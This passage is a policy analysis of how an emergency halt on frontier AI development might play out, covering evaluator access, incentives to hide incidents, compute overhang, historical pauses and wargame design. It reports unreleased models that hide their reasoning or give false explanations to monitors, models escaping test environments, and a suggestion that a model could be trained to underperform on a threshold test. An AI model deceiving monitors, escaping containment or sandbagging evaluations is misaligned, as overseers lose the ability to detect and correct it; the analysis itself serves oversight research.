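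Uranium is also easier to keep track of than a model. Inspectors can weigh it and seal the container, whereas someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original unchanged. If overseers lose sight of the weights for a month, a later count can't prove that nobody copied them. AI development also moves faster than nuclear weapons development. Iraq still had no bomb after ten years of secret work, while AI developers now release a new generation of models within months.

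### How much depends on an invitation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, it held roughly fifteen interviews and saw internal data on compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

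Outsiders would otherwise have had a more reassuring picture. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was less sure in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference bears on a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

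The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

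Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but Anthropic could also cite them during a stop, when it would have more to lose from an unflattering result. A forecaster should therefore check the access agreement for who can end it, how quickly, and whether the evaluator may tell anyone.

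Even full access provides less assurance than it might seem to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. If a stop ended overseers' access, the loss would be real but limited, because nobody yet knows how to do some of the verification they need.

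### What keeps running when only deployment stops

A stop on deployment removes the one model that everybody can examine. In June, Amazon's researchers could find a jailbreak in Fable because it was on sale. Once a model is off the market, its developer decides who may test it.

Stronger models may keep running inside the company. People who spoke to Mills in November said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hide their reasoning or write a false explanation for the people monitoring them. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it exploratory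 and had no plans to release it. An order that covered only deployment would not have affected Model 2.

Internal use can still hurt outsiders. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face breach, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A deployment stop could even increase internal use, because chips that had been serving customers would be free for research. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic might notice if something went wrong, but if it happened at a company without embedded evaluators, outsiders might learn nothing until a victim complained.

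The baseline is also changing. People inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, so the public may no longer see the strongest models even without an order.

### When hiding an incident is cheaper than reporting it

If an emergency stop depends on incident reports, developers will report fewer incidents, and overseers won't be able to tell whether fewer are happening. Similarly, a restaurant that had to close for a month whenever it reported a mouse would report fewer mice, even if it had just as many.

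Let $C$ be what a suspension costs the developer and $q$ the chance that reporting an incident leads to one. Let $d$ be the chance that a hidden incident comes out, and $F$ the fine for hiding it. If officials always suspend a company that they catch hiding an incident, hiding is cheaper when

$$d(F + C) < qC$$

Suppose a model earns \$20 million a day after running costs. A 45-day suspension would then cost the company \$900 million. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident and fine them up to \$2 million a day for being unable to shut down their systems. If the same fine applied to late reports and a hidden incident was discovered after 200 days, the company would owe at most \$370 million. Assume that half of all reported incidents lead to a suspension and that one in five hidden incidents is discovered. The first row of the table gives the average cost of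 reporting an incident and of hiding it, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | \$450 million | \$254 million | Hiding |
| The suspension lasts 90 days | \$900 million | \$434 million | Hiding |
| The fine is \$1 million in total | \$450 million | \$180 million | Hiding |
| The fine is \$8 million a day | \$450 million | \$476 million | Reporting |
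| Two hidden incidents in five come out | \$450 million | \$508 million | Reporting |
| One reported incident in five leads to a suspension | \$180 million | \$254 million | Reporting |

The third row is close to current law in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and sets a maximum fine of \$1 million per violation. As the suspension gets more expensive, the fine matters less, and the choice to report depends on whether $d$ is larger than $q$. Raising the chance of discovery, or treating companies that report promptly more leniently, can therefore encourage reporting more than a moderately larger fine would.

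Executives also care about things the formula leaves out, such as their reputation, their personal liability and other people's safety. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the summer's escapes from test environments themselves, within about a week of each other. This was only weeks after the June directive, so the threat of an order does not silence everyone. But an incident with outside victims is hard to keep secret. Incidents that stayed inside a company would be a better test, though outsiders can't know how many went unreported.

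A developer can also legally avoid incident reports by looking for fewer problems. One trigger in the Kill Switch Act is a system hiding its activity from a monitor, so a company that runs fewer monitors will catch fewer such systems and its record will look better. If incident reports fall after the first emergency stop, a forecaster should check whether testing also fell before concluding that the models have become safer.

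### When a stop lets overseers see more

The North Korean case also contains evidence in favour of stopping. For eight years, inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plants at Yongbyon stayed frozen. They could do so because the deal gave them access.

AI companies have also given outsiders more access when they were in trouble. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models while it was trying to get Fable back. Bot Mutiny reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how it had monitored its internal agents up to 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems. An order that made continued access for evaluators a condition of restarting would use the same incentive.

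*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates dozens of possible measures by how ready the technology is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers rate high, meaning they face no technical hurdles. Auditors based inside companies and surveillance of research rate medium, and chips that report their own location rate low. The ratings cover only technology, so a high rating does not mean that a company or a foreign government would agree to the measure.

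Compute is easy to count because frontier training needs so much of it. Reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips running for a month, assuming a realistic 400 trillion operations a second per chip. They would draw more than 100 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. A better training method is harder to track because its description can fit in an email.

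But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. From outside, a data centre that runs an internal model for AI research looks much like one that serves customers. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a company had switched everything off, but if the order allowed safety research to continue, they would need the company's own records to check that it was doing nothing else. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's compute check suggests that companies guard those records closely.

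For a 45-day halt to training at one American developer, a reasonable starting estimate is a 40% chance that independent evaluators lose some access if the order doesn't mention that access, and 10% if the developer must maintain it to resume training. There is perhaps a 75% chance that the government learns more about the halted model than it otherwise would, because the company wants the order lifted. There may be a one-in-three chance that other developers report noticeably fewer incidents over the following year. Secret training in breach of the order seems unlikely, at about 2%, given the penalties and the number of employees who would have to keep quiet.

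A forecaster can compare lost access with the other effects of a stop by converting it into added annual risk. Suppose a developer's model has a 4% chance of a catastrophic fault in a given year, and overseers would catch such a fault in time half the time with access and a fifth of the time without it. Losing access for the year would then raise the chance of an uncaught fault from 2% to 3.2%. If a stop had a 40% chance of causing that loss, it would add about half a percentage point to the risk.

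## Estimate the rush before a stop and the catch-up after it

People can respond to a stop before it starts and again after it ends. Anyone who sees an order coming has a reason to finish the work it would interrupt. After the order ends, a developer may advance faster than it did before the stop, because chips and ideas have accumulated in the meantime.

The rush before a stop and the catch-up after it can both shrink its benefit. If a developer skips three weeks of testing to beat the deadline and later makes up most of the lost time, a six-week halt may achieve very little.

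### How a trading halt can cause a rush

Stock exchanges provide the best data on rushing. Many of them have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so everybody can see how close the next halt is. The halt is meant to give frightened investors time to think. But an investor who might need to sell today could be unable to during a halt, and so sells early at a worse price. That sale pushes prices closer to the threshold, which makes the next investor more anxious to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

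China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 pm. The fall reached 7% at 1:33 pm, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 am and 7% by 9:58 am, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule the next day.

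The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Researchers disagree about how much of a magnet effect there was. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, although ordinary volatility did not rise. In a comparison period before the rule existed, nearing the same levels had no detectable effect. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts made the market slower to settle on new prices and more volatile. All these studies rely on the same two bad trading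 days.

American data cover a longer period, from 2013 to 2020. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied trading in a contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Volatility and trading rose as the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold. A market that has just fallen 6% would be turbulent anyway, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that the breaker caused the rise. In their theoretical model, which compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker, the breaker makes a steep fall worse.

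Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that a circuit breaker's threshold can backfire if it is too tight for the market's normal ups and downs. China chose 5% for a volatile market, while the first American threshold is 7%.

### What a known trigger would do to AI developers

Nobody has measured a rush by AI developers before a stop order, so we can only infer one from cases like these. The inference is strongest when one company's progress can trigger a stop for everyone. Suppose officials announce they will halt all large training runs once any model passes a certain score on a hacking test. A developer can't prevent a rival from passing it, so it will want to finish its own run first. If every developer reasons this way, they will reach the threshold sooner, just as worried investors do.

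A threshold that stops only the company that crosses it works differently, because the company can influence whether it is stopped. It may slow down just short of the threshold, which could be what officials wanted. It may also delay the test that shows whether a model has crossed it, or train the model to do badly on that test. Expecting a restriction can even drive people away from a field, as may have happened in American stem-cell research before Bush's decision.

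Developers can't easily anticipate an order triggered by an accident, so the rush would come between the accident and the order. The June directive left no such gap, but the FRONTIER Act usually requires notice, which would create one. During the notice period, the developer could finish a training run, customers could hurry through a month's work, and rivals could collect outputs for distillation.

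A rush pays only if the order treats finished work better than unfinished work. Let $p$ be the chance that an order arrives before the work would normally be done, $D$ the cost of the resulting delay, and $R$ what the company expects to lose by hurrying. It gains by hurrying when

$$pD > R$$

If a 45-day delay costs \$900 million, as in the earlier suspension example, and the chance of an order is 20%, hurrying is worth up to \$180 million to the company. The company could easily decide that skipping two weeks of safety tests would cost it less than that, especially since $R$ leaves out most of the harm to other people. A forecaster can check for a rush by comparing how long a developer tested its last few models with how long it tests once officials start hinting at an order.

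### How much compute builds up during a stop

The simplest form of compute overhang arises because chips keep arriving during a stop unless somebody cancels the orders. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it resumes after a one-year stop with four times as much. It would have had those chips anyway, but its best model is now a year behind schedule, so it can take the steps it had planned for that year much faster than it would have without the stop.

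If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures suggest, it doubles every 12 months. A milestone that was 18 months away then arrives after

$$t = 12\log_2\left(2^{18/12} + 2^{s/12} - 1\right)$$

months, where $s$ is the length of a stop that starts immediately.

| Length of stop | Compute on restarting, relative to the start | How late the milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|
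| 45 days | 1.2 times | 0.5 months |
| 135 days | 1.7 times | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 5.2 months |

After a year's halt, the developer fits 18 months of progress into about 11, though it never gets ahead of its original schedule. The faster pace would give people less time to get used to each model and testers less time to find its faults.

Better methods can also accumulate during a halt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a year's halt, four times as many chips could do work that would have required about eleven times as many with the methods available before the halt. A halted developer would probably improve its methods more slowly, since its researchers couldn't learn from large experiments, although they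 could still read what others published.

Compute may also grow more slowly than the table assumes. A company that can't train may order fewer chips, and investors may not lend it money for data centres. Both would be more likely in a year-long national halt than in a 45-day order against one company, whose suppliers would barely have time to change their deliveries.

### When catching up faster is safer

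*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that whether rapid catch-up is more dangerous than steady progress depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in ability.

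A mountain road with falling rocks and sharp bends has both kinds of danger. The danger from rocks grows with the time a car spends under the cliff, while the danger from bends depends on how many there are. A driver who waits in the valley for a faster car will spend less time under the rocks.

Gan's calculation goes as follows:

1. The modelled period is much like the 18-month race in Gan's race model, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. Over that period, ability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1.
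2. The hazard per month is $[h(F) + k(F)v]\,e^{-S}$. Here $h$ is state hazard, $k$ is step hazard per unit of ability, $v$ is the speed of progress and $S$ is safety knowledge.
3. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Gan again starts from a probability of 75%, which makes $H$ about 1.386, and assumes that half of it is state hazard.
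4. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so $S$ stays at zero, and the developer pauses for 12 months at the start. The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.0282.
5. Compute quadruples during the pause. The developer then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have, which saves 0.201 of state hazard.
6. Total step hazard stays the same, because the developer still makes the same gains in ability.
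7. $H$ falls by about 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to 70.3%.

In this example, the pause is useful because of the overhang. A late pause loses this benefit because the developer then spends the year with a much more dangerous model. Gan puts the turning point at month 12.8. The other late and middle rows below come from the same formulas.

| Month in which a 12-month pause starts | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard saved later | Probability of catastrophe |
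|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70.3% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70.1% |
| 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75.0% |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 82.7% |

The bottom row matters because officials are most likely to order an emergency stop when a model already looks dangerous. Gan's pause halts development but leaves the latest model in use. An order that also withdrew that model would remove much of the hazard of waiting.

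The favourable result also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. Under that assumption, a developer that moves twice as fast doubles its step hazard per month but takes each step in half the time, so each step is as dangerous as before. This is like assuming a driver can take a bend at twice the speed with no greater chance of a crash. Gan, following Trammell and Aschenbrenner, warns that if danger rises faster than speed, catching up could add risk.

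Changing that assumption alone can reverse the result. If doubling the speed also doubles the danger of each step, a 12-month pause at the start raises total step hazard by about 0.29, which more than cancels the saving of 0.173. The probability of catastrophe rises to nearly 78%. With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, the pause stops helping once doubling the speed makes each step about 55% more dangerous. Nobody knows the real figure, but skipped tests and tired engineers would both raise it.

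The result also holds only if danger increases steeply with ability. If every model were equally dangerous to have around, a pause in which nobody learned anything would add risk by adding time.

Safety research has a much larger effect than either kind of hazard in Gan's example. If the developer spends the year's research compute on safety and then resumes at its old pace, the probability falls from 75% to 15%. This figure relies on a guessed rate of learning, which Gan chose to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of what careful regulation could achieve. Still, a forecaster should find out what the developer will do during the halt before trying to estimate the exact size of the overhang. The effect of a pause also depends on the starting probability. If that had been 10%, the pause without any learning would have cut it by only about one point.

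### The case that a pause backfires

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the GPT-4 era that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Researchers learn to make AI safe by finding and correcting faults in real models, and a pause would leave them with only weak models to study. Hardware would keep improving during the pause. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes Belrose's calculation that if chips' value for money doubles every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years. If the pause ended all at once, AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes. Lifting it gradually would help, but countries that had kept developing AI would create pressure to lift it quickly.

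This is mainly an argument against long pauses. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 3.5% in 45 days. The 19% increase in the earlier table comes from developers buying more chips, and even that is modest. The point about weak models also applies less now, because current models are much more useful for safety research and an emergency stop could let researchers keep studying the model that caused alarm. If the order denied them access to it, Belrose's objection would apply again.

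In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Overhang is one of them. Several others need a long or worldwide pause, such as a recession, a totalitarian system of enforcement or a temporary ban that never ends. But some could follow from a short order against one company:

- The stop comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they resist a later one that is needed.
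- Work continues elsewhere, perhaps with less careful developers.
- An exemption for national security moves work from civilian companies to the military, where fewer people can see it.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, so the list helps check a forecast for omissions but can't be used to show that a pause is bad on balance. Bostrom is fairly positive about a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom also thinks a pause improves safety most when it comes late, once a very capable system exists for researchers to examine. Gan's model supports this only under some conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learned early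 becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year of safety work moves from the beginning to month 9.

### How advocates of a pause reply

PauseAI calls overhang a serious concern. To address it, PauseAI proposes that a pause also cover relevant hardware improvements and last until people know how to build safe AI. It would also let regulators approve particular training runs so that safety researchers could learn from larger models. These proposals suit an open-ended treaty much better than an emergency order. Commerce can't stop the world's chip factories for 45 days, and a provisional order lapses even if people still don't know how to build safe AI.

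Some supporters of restraint worry that development would restart automatically after a pause. Wiblin reports an argument for a moratorium instead, because society would then have to decide to resume. Carlsmith supports slowing AI when safety requires it, but counts overhangs among the possible harms. He would avoid a single stop and restart, and prefers a system in which developers must meet a standard before each new stage. Under that system, extra chips alone would not let a developer jump several stages at once.

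The historical evidence about overhang is somewhat reassuring, though less than it first appears. A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one reasonably good example, the land speed record. Progress on the record largely stopped with the Second World War, while aircraft makers developed jet engines. In 1963 someone put a jet engine in a record-breaking car, and speeds rose sharply for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend. Progress in optical cables also stalled and then jumped, but the stall was due to technical difficulties, not a ban.

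Overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and researchers move on, and suppliers lose their best customer. AI companies buy most of the chips designed for AI, so a long pause would slow chip makers down. Little of this would happen in 45 days. A short stop would therefore lack some of the conditions that have prevented catch-up elsewhere, but it would also leave less to catch up on.

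### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The search for overhangs covered technical records, so it could easily miss a military case. The United States and the Soviet Union both rushed to carry out nuclear tests before their pause in testing, and the Soviet Union caught up very quickly when the pause ended.

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. American weapons laboratories had ten weeks, and they carried out 29 tests in October alone, compared with 32 in the whole of 1957. They conducted four of the October tests on the final day and cancelled another because bad weather had delayed it past midnight. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, then stopped as well.

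Neither country had signed anything. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It carried out 57 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 50 megatons. The United States responded with underground tests within two weeks, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

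Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts thought the Soviet Union must have prepared for at least a year while the pause was still in force, and that few people in Washington doubted that the American lead had shrunk badly. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. These judgements concerned an opponent's secret programme and were made at the height of the Cold War.

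The number of tests gives a rough measure of the rebound. The Soviet Union conducted 36 tests in 1958, a pace that would have produced about 150 between November 1958 and the end of 1962. It conducted 137, nearly all of them in the last 16 months. So it made up most of the missing tests, measured against a pace that the rush of 1958 had probably inflated. This kind of overhang builds up when designers keep working and only the final step stops. A halt to large training runs would have a similar effect if developers could continue planning them.

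The pause did spare the world almost three years of fallout from American and Soviet tests. Burr and Montford (2003) describe how pressure on both sides ended it and shaped the treaty that followed. After testing resumed, public fear of fallout helped force negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and in August 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The failed pause may have made that agreement easier by showing people what resumed testing was like, but no one can say whether a treaty would have come sooner or later without the pause.

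### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research twice without an obvious rush to catch up afterward. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The group worried, among other things, that bacteria could acquire resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Scientists generally complied, although the request was voluntary.

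The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules in 1976 and relaxed them from the end of the decade, as experience suggested that the danger was lower than people had feared. The field then grew quickly, but it had been growing quickly before, so there is no clear sign that the pause caused a surge.

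The other pause began on 17 October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Researchers had no warning, so they had no time to rush. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them, partly because some were useful for public health.

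Officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits during the pause. Their advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, but required a special review of each worrying project before funding it. By early 2019, reviewers had approved two influenza projects from laboratories that had been at the centre of the controversy. The restart was slow and selective. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

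These cases suggest that a pause can end without a surge if people have agreed on conditions for restarting. They are weaker evidence about compute overhang, because virologists did not come back to four times as much equipment. The virologists also had less reason to race than AI developers, who might lose their best customers, rather than a publication, by restarting a month after a rival.

Temporary halts can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months, but they never reopened. If a halt becomes permanent, there is no catch-up to estimate, but the forecast has to count everything the halted work would have produced.

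A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a rush before a 45-day halt to training at one American developer is 5% if the order takes effect at once, and 50% if the developer has 30 days' notice. There is perhaps a 60% chance that the developer makes up at least half of the lost time within 18 months. The chance that such a small catch-up noticeably increases the danger seems to be around 3%. For a year-long national halt that ended on a single day, 25% would be a more sensible estimate of that chance, and it would be higher if developers had spent the year preparing their next training runs and had done little safety work.

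## Rehearse the stop with scenarios and games

The estimates so far treat the responses of rivals, staff, users and overseers separately. In a real stop, these groups would react to each other as well as to the order. A rehearsal can reveal those interactions, much as a fire drill can reveal a problem that timing each floor separately would miss, such as everybody gathering where the fire engine has to park.

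A rehearsal can reveal moves that nobody listed and reactions to reactions. An American official planning the June directive would probably have thought about Anthropic, its customers and China. But according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the French presidential candidate of President Macron's party, and the Dutch right-winger Geert Wilders used the directive to call for European AI sovereignty. If European governments started buying only European models, American developers might lobby against the next order because the last one had lost them European sales.

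In a written scenario, one author or team decides every party's moves and sets out how events could unfold, with dates and causes. In a game, people play the parties and choose their own moves. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a written scenario in which a fictional company withdraws a model after it causes deaths, and Congress then makes developers give the government their models' weights for testing. Congress's response seems natural in the written version, but someone playing Congress in a game might have gone into recess instead. Games are therefore better at surprising their designers, while scenarios are better for technical detail and for events that take years.

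### How to run a one-day exercise

The exercise below tests a 45-day provisional order, issued under the FRONTIER Act, that halts training at one developer. It needs twelve players (six in the morning and six in the afternoon), two note-takers and a facilitator, who also speaks for anyone the players don't represent, such as the press or Congress.

| Role | Aim | Private information |
|---|---|---|
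| Commerce Secretary | Prevent a disaster and keep the President's support | Testers reproduced the fault in only three of five attempts |
| Stopped developer | Restart soon with its team intact | An older model, still on sale, may have the same fault |
| Domestic rival | Gain customers and avoid an order of its own | It has never tested for this fault |
| Foreign government | Avoid both an accident and falling further behind | Its spies can see when American data centres go quiet |
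| Developer's staff | Keep their careers and their consciences | Forty researchers have job offers that expire on Friday |
| Court | Apply the law | Only what the parties file |

1. A week earlier, the planners write down every move they expect from each role and seal the list. Otherwise they will remember having expected everything.
2. They assign players to the morning or afternoon by lot.
3. Players read their role before they read about the situation. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong recommends this order in a review of the evidence on role-playing, *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*.
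4. The facilitator gives the opening order only to the roles that would really receive it.
5. The group plays three turns of 40 minutes, which cover days 0 to 10, days 11 to 45 and the six months after that. Players can meet privately or together, and each hands in a written action before time runs out. The facilitator then tells each role what it could have seen.
6. The note-takers record every move that is not on the sealed list, with what prompted it and who reacted.
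7. The afternoon group, which has not spoken to the morning group, plays the same game with one condition changed. For example, the Secretary might publish the order and the evidence on day 0.
8. Both groups then meet for an hour to explain their decisions.

### Two turns of an invented game

**Days 0 to 10.** The Secretary halts the training of a model called Heron, which has learned to copy itself out of a locked test environment. The order is not published. The developer asks for a hearing and tells its staff to keep quiet. One of the researchers with a Friday deadline tells a recruiter at the rival company why so many people are suddenly free. The rival tests its own model, finds the same fault and pauses training, but tells nobody in case the Secretary orders it to halt too.

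**Days 11 to 45.** The developer hears that the rival's interviewers have been asking unusually specific questions about Heron. It guesses why and tells the Secretary, since an order against both companies would protect its lead. The rival offers its test results in return for a promise that it won't receive an order. The foreign government sees two American developers go quiet within the same two weeks. It concludes that the US government has moved them into a secret military project, and tells its own companies to speed up.

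The separate estimates in earlier sections covered departing staff, a rival's pause and an unreported fault, but not a foreign government that mistakes a safety stop for a weapons programme. If that move came up in a real game, the planners could consider telling the foreign government about the order privately on day 0. They could also check whether the mistake disappeared in the afternoon, when the order was public.

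### What exercises have found about races

The best-known game about AI races is Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session, which lasts four or five hours and has four teams playing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work". The creators also find the board game more instructive than their online version. A one-day exercise that compares two short runs may therefore lose some depth.

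By 2024, Intelligence Rising's facilitators had run 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. They reported that racing repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and that good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between rivals. Players often reached international agreements, but the agreements were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are closer to impressions than to measurements, because they come from the facilitators' reflections on a game that some of them had designed. They suggest that a stop can make an agreement possible, and that planners should then spend a turn of the game trying to break that agreement.

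*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a race to superintelligence, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises. The project still runs such games, and others have adapted the format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the organisers first ran the exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, a sensible precaution for anyone new to the format.

Someone who played two of the AI Futures Project's games described opposite endings. In one, a competent US president who was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, and the AIs won. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't share its fears, and even partners such as Brazil would not support its proposal. China also had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.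 Other participants thought China could have played more boldly. Each version was played only once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the country in charge and how much from the players.

In the China game, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. Each month of chip production in Taiwan was then larger relative to the compute that remained, so Taiwan became more important to everyone. A plan to stop AI development by force should account for this effect, though an order that only switches chips off would not cause it.

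### What RAND's exercises have found about emergencies

RAND has run more AI crisis exercises than any other group has reported running. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. Usually, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the President's national security advisers. They discuss a crisis, then receive a second briefing in which it has worsened.

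Girven describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Nobody plays the developer or China in this format, and RAND writes the second briefing in advance, so the exercises can show what officials would want to know but not how a rival would respond to their decisions.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players later learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with officials as players. In all four, players doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale, and they wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones. They expected their emergency measures to have serious secondary effects on society and the economy,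 but did not know what those would be and asked for more analysis, which should be done before an emergency.

Players' existing beliefs also shaped their advice. In another RAND scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, within a year. An American company then claims to have already built it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage wanted more aggressive action. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Organisers of an exercise on a stop should therefore record beforehand what each player believes about the race, since the results may otherwise reflect little more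 than who was invited.

No published exercise from 2026 seems to have started with a shutdown order. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest one, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public money and the government's public support. To act against the developer, ministers had to admit their own failure and damage a company they regarded as a national asset. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

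In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared, which removed the leverage the government had in the first turn. Shamir and colleagues chose this twist, so it is not evidence that such a competitor would appear. But GLM-5.2 did appear four days after the June suspension began, and any rehearsal of a stop should probably include a similar release.

The officials also spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would give American officials a starting point, though they would still have to decide what counted as "imminent" during the crisis.

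### AI 2040: a written slowdown

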